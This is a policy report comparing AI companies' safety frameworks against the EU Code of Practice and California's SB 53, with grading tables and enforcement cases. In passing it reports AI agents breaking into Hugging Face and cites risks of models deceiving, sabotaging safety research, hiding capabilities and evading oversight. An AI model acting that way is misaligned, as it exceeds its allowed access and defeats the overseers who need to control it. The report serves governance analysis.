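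The Commission can start by requesting information from a company. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. This evaluation would test the company's claims directly, which outside graders working from documents cannot do.

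In October 2026 the Commission was drafting procedural rules for these cases. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies could access the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

The most specific step so far came in November, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Shortly before enforcement began, agents running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new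 frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

If that break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had five days from learning of its models' involvement to send a first report. Companies don't have to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met this deadline. The duty may not have applied, because Hugging Face is an American platform and the Commission was still asking how far the incidents affected the EU.

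Some campaigners think the Commission is moving too slowly. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped to organise an open letter on the subject, told Joana Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". In November a group that included The Future Society and the researcher Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond requesting information and to use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The group also argued that the EU needs to be able to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. The AI Office reads fuller documents than any outside grader, but it still relies on the companies' accounts until it tests the models itself.

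## Company frameworks set beside the EU Code

In late 2025, months before the Commission could impose fines, the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compared the largest AI companies' published frameworks with the measures in the Code's safety chapter. The Index grades the industry twice a year.

### The institute's grading sheets

The institute's staff made tables in which the first column paraphrases the relevant measures of the Code and each other column has notes on one company. They found five frameworks to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI), most entries read "No safety framework publicly found".

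The tables follow SaferAI's method for rating frameworks. They cover how a company identifies risks, where it sets its thresholds, which safeguards it applies and who is responsible. After reading the tables, independent reviewers, not the staff, gave each company one letter grade for its whole framework, so no company has a score for any single measure of the Code.

Two of the five documents, OpenAI's April update and Anthropic's May update, predate the final Code of 10 July 2025. Meta's version came out four days after the Code, which Meta then declined to sign. Only Google DeepMind and xAI had signed the safety chapter and also revised their frameworks since the Code was published.

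### Measure 4.1 and five sets of thresholds

Under Measure 4.1, a company defines the risk levels it uses to decide whether to go ahead. The staff paraphrased this as a promise of "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", with a safety margin and an explanation of how the thresholds guide decisions.

The Code's wording, which METR quotes, differs slightly from the institute's paraphrase. It requires measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", so a company can comply by stating what a model can do, without estimating how likely a disaster is. It also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, a condition the paraphrase omits.

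The Future of Life Institute recorded these thresholds:

| Company | Thresholds | Numbers | What happens when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two for CBRN weapons, two for automated AI research, and a checkpoint for autonomy | Only in the higher AI research threshold | Stronger sets of safeguards, described in words; the company had not yet defined the fourth set |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" for each risk it tracks | Only in the Critical threshold for AI research | Security and misuse safeguards at High, a halt to development at Critical |
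| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | None | A recommended level of security for each misuse threshold |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical, based on threat scenarios | None | Release, hold back or stop development |
| xAI | One limit for biological and chemical risks, one for loss of control | Both | Nothing specific |

Four of the five companies relied on descriptions. That doesn't by itself breach Measure 4.1, because testers can sometimes measure what a description refers to, as with OpenAI's 2021 baseline for novices. But the staff found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests or scores. OpenAI does not state how far beyond that baseline a model must take novices, so two teams could run the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

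Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. It keeps a list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shares the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. With this list, its thresholds may be more measurable than they look in the sheet.

Companies also have an argument for defining thresholds in words. Microsoft, which the institute did not grade, wrote in its framework that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" across models while the science is young. A fixed test score can turn out to be the wrong threshold once people understand the test better. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the Code makes companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, so that they have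 less discretion around the time of release. A loosely worded threshold leaves much of that decision until after the results are in, when a launch may be close.

### xAI's numbers

xAI is the only one of the five with numbers for every threshold. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty.

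The institute's staff noted that neither number is tied to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether 1 in 20 is low enough. Suppose a model answers 3% of restricted questions, which is within the limit. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 such questions has about a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit offers little protection if that person needs a single missing fact, but it may be more than enough if they need forty correct answers in a row.

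xAI's refusal-rate thresholds also do not fit Measure 4.1, which calls for tiers based on what the model can do, because a refusal rate measures how well the safeguards work. A far more capable model that refused equally often would get the same result, although the answers it did give could do much more harm. On this reading, the company with the most measurable thresholds is also the furthest from the Code's text. METR still counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds because its table recorded only whether a policy had them.

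One tier in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the connections that xAI's tiers lack. A model reaches METR's tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR's reason for this threshold is that such a model could carry out damaging attacks for no more than it costs to hire human experts. The company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights before it develops such a model, and must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities before releasing it. Both the threshold and the safeguards are specific enough for a reader to dispute.

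### The four compulsory risks

The Code requires signatories to assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The table below compares these with the risks that the Future of Life Institute and METR found in the frameworks of late 2025. "Partly" under loss of control means that the company covered little beyond models that automate AI research, which is one way people might lose control of AI.

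| Company | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Partly | Under evaluation | No |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research | Partly | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on an exploratory basis |
| Meta | Biological and chemical only | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

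Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risks. Anthropic had considered persuasive AI but left it out because, after consulting experts, it judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". Signatories to the Code can't use that reason, because the Code requires them to cover manipulation even if it is poorly understood.

Companies must also look for risks that nobody has listed. Meta described the clearest procedure. It holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, then designs tests for them. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other severe risks might arise. Anthropic and OpenAI used adversarial testing and paid outsiders to find flaws. These methods may reveal new dangers, but they mostly reveal weaknesses in existing safeguards. xAI had no specific process.

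The last part of risk identification is modelling how a harm would come about. Meta published its threat scenarios but withheld the details of how someone would carry them out. xAI named five critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons and said its models should not give detailed help with any of them, but it did not combine the steps into scenarios. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described modelling threats but did not publish their full threat models. Publishing a complete account of how to cause a catastrophe would be dangerous, so graders should expect this gap.

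### Safeguards and the people who decide

The Future of Life Institute found that the companies wrote more about the goals of their safeguards than about the methods. Anthropic named the kinds of attackers that its security should and should not be able to stop, which is close to what the Code requires, but described its measures as high-level outcomes. Google DeepMind referred to security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and left out the concrete measures, explaining that it expected them to change. OpenAI gave illustrative examples. Meta listed possible measures without committing to a fixed set, and xAI did not connect its measures to its two numbers.

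Some frameworks were more exact about when to test. Anthropic ran a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further training. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its main ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, the company tested more often and sped up work on its safeguards. That response is better evidence than a promise because it shows the mechanism working on a real model.

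The Code also covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits the process. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions and reported them to the board. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, leaders could reject its advice, and a board committee could reverse the leaders' decisions. Meta left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team". xAI did not explain who decided, and neither Meta nor xAI mentioned audits.

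The staff took most of their notes on Google DeepMind's decision-making from version 2.0 of its framework, although the column was headed version 3.0. They marked the entries that came from version 2.0. Frameworks that companies keep revising are hard to compare, because a passage missing from the new version may reflect a change of policy or only a shorter text.

### Outside testers, by the companies' own account

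The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules with each company's latest model, because external testing is done on particular models. Its table relies heavily on the companies' own answers to a survey.

- **Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5:** The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested early versions, both for signs of misalignment such as deception. The sheet lists no outside tests for weapons or cyberattacks.
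- **OpenAI, GPT-5:** Nine named groups tested the model, some of them without its safeguards. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.
- **Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Unnamed organisations had between three and five weeks. They could switch off the filters but had no version trained without refusals.
- **xAI, Grok 4:** Unnamed evaluators had more than five weeks and a version without refusals or filters.
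- **Meta, Llama 4:** The staff found no mention of external testing.

The Code suggests giving testers 20 business days. By that standard, OpenAI's testers had too little time, Google DeepMind's may or may not have had enough, and xAI's had plenty. OpenAI's account is still the easiest to check, because outsiders can ask its testers what happened and METR published its own report on GPT-5. xAI gave the best answers on time and access, but nobody can confirm them without knowing who the testers were.

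The independence of OpenAI's nine groups is harder to judge. One of them, Microsoft's red team, would struggle to meet the Code's test of independence because Microsoft sits with OpenAI on a joint safety board. OpenAI also had the final say on which findings went into its safety report, and finished external testing only after deploying GPT-5 widely inside the company.

Z.ai told the institute that it had allowed outside testing with no limit on the number of queries. One of its testers is a research academy under China's industry ministry. Z.ai has no published framework, so its answers show that a company may do some of what the Code calls for without publishing one.

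### The grades of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer documents and adds Mistral. Its seven reviewers included Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, though not all graded every subject. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
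|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ (1.32) | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | F | F (0.33) | Not graded |

The averages use the American scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 and a D- is worth 0.7. The institute seems to have rounded down. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+, the grade in the report's main text, and would raise xAI from an F to a D-. Because the letters depend on the rounding, the order of the companies is more reliable.

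Reviewers graded frameworks on a written scale. A B required defined thresholds and oversight with only minor gaps, while a C meant a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance. Reviewers praised Anthropic for its definitions and threat modelling and for promising outside reviews. They criticised OpenAI for letting leaders override its advisory group, and Google DeepMind for not making clear who could stop a release. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still received the highest grade.

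An F meant that the company had no credible framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, yet both received a D-, only slightly below xAI, which has published one. The reviewers gave the two companies some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Each reviewer could weigh the evidence in their own way. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot work out how much the lack of a framework lowered the two companies' grades.

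### What changed in the documents

The 2026 sheets show that Anthropic now has two relevant documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. The March 2026 version of the compliance framework has two tiers for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, including manipulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy, by then at version 3.2, still covers neither manipulation nor cyber offence.

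A grader would therefore find all four risks only in the compliance document, because the better-known policy covers just two. The compliance document's tiers are still descriptions of capabilities, so it remains unclear whether its thresholds are measurable.

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 and added loss of control to the risks it covers. It also added scores on hacking tests to its cyber thresholds, but disclosed no specific thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its main threshold used to depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Now a model reaches the high level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one. A model as dangerous as a competitor's could fall below the old threshold, but is much less likely to fall below the new one.

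xAI's framework had not changed since August 2025, so the reviewers had the same two numbers in front of them.

### State laws as context

In the 2026 sheets, the first column also includes provisions from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The institute wrote that it provided this mapping "solely as contextual material", and that the mapping set no grading thresholds and was not an official rubric. The institute encouraged reviewers to use their own judgement. The sheets also summarise Chinese rules, so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies only by US and European expectations.

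Google DeepMind's C therefore does not measure compliance with the Code or any statute. The disclaimer is clearer than the one in the UK guide, but the layout still influences the reviewers, who see a legal requirement on the left and a company's policy on the right. An empty or thin entry then looks like a shortfall.

The mapping does make some comparisons easy that reviewers would otherwise have to research. The three state laws define catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies have drawn the line in different places:

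- Anthropic's compliance document uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.
- xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion.
- OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's damage threshold is at least a hundred times the one in the state laws. An incident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under those laws but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI may well prevent such incidents with the same safeguards, or cover them in another document, but a reader could not tell from the framework alone.

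### Mistral's F

Mistral came last in the index. According to the sheets, it has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code but has not published a framework. The staff filled its column with the text of the Seoul commitments in place of company policy, marked "just for reference".

The F is good evidence that Mistral has not kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework. It says much less about the Code. There are at least three possibilities:

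1. None of Mistral's models poses systemic risk in the legal sense, so the safety chapter asks nothing of it yet.
2. One of them does, and Mistral has given the AI Office a framework that outsiders have not seen.
3. One of them does, and Mistral has no framework, in which case it is not doing what it signed up to do.

The grade would be the same in all three cases. The index lists Mistral Large 3 as the company's main model but does not establish whether it meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The institute called the contrast between Mistral's result and Europe's leading role in AI regulation "European dissonance". That criticism would be fair only in the third case.

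### METR's comparison without marks

METR added passages from the Code and California's SB 53 to the December 2025 edition of its comparison of twelve frameworks. In the section on thresholds, it quotes the companies first, then Measure 4.1 and SB 53's clause on thresholds. It does not score the companies against either text or state which comply.

This leaves more of the comparison to readers, but they can see the original words on both sides. For example, they can spot the mismatch between xAI's reference to "quantitative thresholds" and the Code's requirement that tiers be based on capabilities. The institute's paraphrase emphasizes clear and measurable thresholds, which makes the mismatch harder to see.

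METR's example framework, which it updated in August 2025 and again that November, starts instead from the Code and shows what a company might write to follow it. A key marks which passages come from the Code, which come from SB 53 and which METR added. The November version includes quick tests each time effective computing power doubles, a stricter threshold than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's policy at the time.

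A grader who checked METR's example against the Code item by item would probably give it close to full marks, since METR wrote it to match. But METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code or SB 53, and says it does not believe the document is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Signatories to the Code commit to having a state-of-the-art framework and to proceeding only if the risk is acceptable. A company could therefore copy the example, pass an item-by-item check and still not meet the Code.

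### Omissions and contradictions

The comparisons are weakest as evidence of a legal breach when they rely on something missing from a document. Meta never signed the Code, signatories can have unpublished versions, and some of what the graders looked for may not belong in a framework.

In its key, METR reads the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the company will carry out commitments 2 to 6, which run from risk identification to security. It classes most processes for the later commitments, such as model reporting and record-keeping, as additions. On that reading, a company could have an internal audit function that satisfies the Code without mentioning it in its framework, and the institute's sheets would still record no mention of audits.

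A statement that conflicts with the Code is stronger evidence than an omission, because an unpublished annex is less likely to resolve the conflict. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Measure 4.2 allows a company to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. xAI could reply that one benchmark is not its whole assessment, but its only thresholds are benchmark scores, so it would have to explain what else the assessment includes.

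OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards in light of the risk other developers' models already create. It would do so only if it said so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm did not rise, and its safeguards remained stronger than the other developers'. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

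The Code has no exception based on what competitors do. But in its compliance document, Anthropic judges the remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm, which is much closer to the Code's approach. If the AI Office challenged the company over its policy, Anthropic could point to the compliance document, and the AI Office would have to find out which document Anthropic's staff had used when they decided to release a model.

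## California's SB 53 and the frameworks it requires

Anthropic wrote its compliance document because of California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks. It also prohibits them from violating their own frameworks, which none of the earlier texts did.

### Whom the law covers

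*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), archived in AGORA, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. A hypothetical developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ on later training would pass the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

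SB 53 requires a framework only from a "large frontier developer," meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the statute, an investor counts as an affiliate only if it controls the developer or both have the same controlling owner, although the law firm Steptoe warned that affiliates might include major investors.

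Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models without publishing a framework. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

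### What counts as a catastrophe

As in the other state laws, the size of a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
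- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers cyberattacks more narrowly than the EU Code does. In the invented example of a criminal group that uses a model to attack several hospitals, the attack would probably fall outside California's definition even if more than 50 patients died, because people direct it. SB 53's list of risks also omits harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

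SB 53 is stricter in one respect than some companies have been. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). A company therefore can't dismiss a danger because a competitor's model gives the same answers, as Meta could when its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

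### The ten elements of a framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. Building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework.
2. Defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them. The thresholds may have several tiers.
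3. Applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs new disclosures.
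7. Securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, which the law defines separately.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that the company carries out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

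None of the ten items requires a company to promise to stop developing or deploying a model. The law does not name any particular standard in the first item, so companies choose which ones to cite.

### One element, and how it comes to bind a company

The item on third parties (5) shows how little the law requires of a framework's content. A company that writes that it may consult outside experts would comply, as would one that writes that an independent evaluator will test every new model for at least 20 business days before release, because both have described their approach. Even a company that never uses outsiders could probably comply by saying so. Steptoe advises developers that do not follow the listed practices that they will have to report this publicly. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill noted that it "does not prescribe any particular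 standards for these plans".

Under SB 53, presence scoring is close to the legal test. A grader who looks for a passage on each of the ten subjects checks roughly what the Attorney General would check to decide whether a company has published a compliant document.

The legal test becomes more demanding once the framework is public. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If both of the companies above release a model that no outsider has tested, the first has complied with its framework, which says only that it *may* consult experts, but the second has broken the law.

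Lawyers advising a company will notice this, so the law does give companies a reason to write vaguely. But the second company's promise also brings benefits, such as better grades and customers' trust. Before 2026, the company could have gained these and then quietly ignored the promise. It can still change its mind, but it must now publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The statute is unclear about which version binds the company in the meantime. If the new one takes effect as soon as managers approve it, a company could weaken a promise, release a model the next day, and tell the public four weeks later.

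Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If the first company falsely claimed that outsiders had tested its model, it would violate this rule even though its framework had promised no tests.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog that finds a violation can do no more than complain. Most of the evidence is inside the company, and the law's whistleblower protection is meant to bring it out. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the Attorney General, and can sue the company themselves if it retaliates.

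SB 53's penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for the first company and $300 million for the second. California could seek a larger total by counting several violations, but the statute does not define a single violation, which could be a release, a day, or a sentence of the framework that the company broke.

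The law's more certain benefit to outside graders is a deadline. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the day it deploys a new model. The Seoul text sets no such deadline and does not define deployment, which left Google room to defend its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still try to fit an "experimental" release into that exception, but it would have to argue that giving millions of users access was mainly for development or evaluation.

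Companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish. They must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A grader should therefore at least see that something has been removed, whereas under the EU Code a grader often can't tell whether a passage was left out or kept confidential.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

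The first public test of SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the subsequent complaint by the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories a year earlier.

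According to the complaint, the framework requires special safeguards to stop a model at the high cyber level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release, and that this broke the law and the company's promise.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It reads its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on proxy tests and the views of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published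 with the model.

The case depends on two questions, the first of which is whether reaching the high cyber level is enough to trigger the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were clear and accused OpenAI of calling them ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. Under the framework's general rule, as quoted by METR, a model at the high level needs, before deployment, safeguards that sufficiently minimise "the associated risk of severe harm". This partly supports the Midas Project, because the level alone triggers some safeguards, but it leaves open whether they include protection against a deceptive model.

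If OpenAI is right on the first question, the second is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's experts could still be right, since completing well-defined benchmark tasks is not the same as working independently for months. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's judgement, which rested on proxy tests and internal opinion about a model the company wanted to release.

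The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If the framework was ambiguous, the company could have amended it before the release and published its reasons, as the law allows. Instead, it both interpreted and applied the rule in the model's safety report. The exception for good faith and reasonableness might not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements and not failures to follow a framework. A court would have to decide how to read an ambiguous promise, and the statute has no rule for that.

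Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office later announced a subpoena to OpenAI, but the announcement concerns cybersecurity incidents and does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

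### Separate documents for the law

The Midas Project based its complaint on a document that OpenAI had first written as a voluntary policy. Companies have since begun to separate their voluntary policies from the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

On 19 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would address SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary account of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI, with capability tiers for each.

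OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says the document is both its framework under the Californian law and the public summary that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

| | Document for legal compliance | Voluntary policy |
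|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
| Can California penalise the company for not following it? | Yes | Probably not, unless it counts as part of the legal framework |

OpenAI's governance framework repeats the high threshold from its Preparedness Framework as its second tier for CBRN weapons, including the comparison with the tools available in 2021. But the governance framework sets the bar for severe harm at 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is close to the law's figures and far below the Preparedness Framework's, so it also covers much smaller disasters.

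OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is firmer than its governance framework about stopping development. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the critical level. In the governance framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also says that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for continued development, which implies that other models may not be, but it does not explicitly promise to halt development.

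A presence check would still give the governance framework ten out of ten, since OpenAI has something on every subject in the statute. Several of the passages commit it to very little:

- **Mitigations (3):** OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures but does not attach specific ones to its risk tiers.
- **Third parties (5):** OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, much like the first company in the example above.
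- **Internal use (10):** The processes apply to models used internally only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The statute treats that risk as one example of a wider category.

These choices would make a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex harder to bring today. The Midas Project was able to point to specific safeguards tied to a specific cyber level, and the governance framework has no such link. The group could argue that the Preparedness Framework is still binding, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices and refers readers to the older one for details of who approves deployments. OpenAI could answer that it named only the governance framework as its framework under the law.

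Anthropic's split had a similar effect. In its December announcement, the company praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. Two months later it replaced its scaling policy and dropped the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic calls the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" in its first line. The change was public, but the pledge had been in a document that the new law probably did not cover. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have been legally required to keep it until it changed the framework, and to publish the change with a justification.

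A grader who wants to know whether a company complies with SB 53 should read its compliance document. The voluntary policy is the better source, and sometimes the only one, for what the company says it would do about the worst risks. The grader should score the two documents separately. Taking OpenAI's tiers from one and its rule on development from the other would produce a score for a framework that OpenAI could not be held to in full.

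### Stanford's analysis of the law

Researchers have also applied gap analysis to the statute itself. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles for AI governance and names the main gap under each.

| Principle | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1, vague | No ban on deploying dangerous models |
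| Security | 2, partial | No specified threat model, and no compulsory red teaming |
| Accountability | 1, vague | No independent audits |
| Governance | 1, vague | No dedicated regulator |
| Transparency | 2, partial | Plenty of disclosure, but no check that readers understand it |
| Human-centred design | 1, vague | No compulsory ability to shut a model down |
| Data stewardship | 0, absent | Nothing on the origin or quality of training data |
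| Reliability | 1, vague | No continuous validation |
| Explainability | 0, absent | No requirement to explain how models reach their answers |
| Cooperation | 2, partial | Some sharing through incident reports, but no duty to join an information-sharing body |

The ratings add up to 11. If the top level is 3, that is 11 out of 30, or 37%, although Stanford gives no total. Two of the zeros are weak evidence of whether the law does its job, because legislators wrote it to address catastrophic risk, not the ownership of training data. Marking it down for leaving that out is like grading a company's safety framework against all 42 practices in the UK guide.

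The gaps in safety, accountability and governance matter more, and the statute confirms them. A company may release a model it considers dangerous if its framework permits the release. The company does not need an auditor, and the statute splits responsibility among the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology. Stanford notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance.

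Stanford concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", while good governance needs proven capabilities and verified compliance. That is slightly unfair, because a company can be fined for departing from the intentions it discloses. But the description is accurate for a framework that mostly says what the company "may" do, since it contains few commitments to enforce.

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) is an earlier scoring of the bill against the same principles. It carries a note that it is the unedited output of Claude Opus 4.1, while the later gap analysis has no such note. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies the law now regulates. This did not necessarily bias the earlier scoring, but readers should check the scores against the bill before relying on them.

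### The state's case against OpenAI

California's first large case against a frontier developer over its safety practices arose from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. His office was monitoring the industry's broader compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

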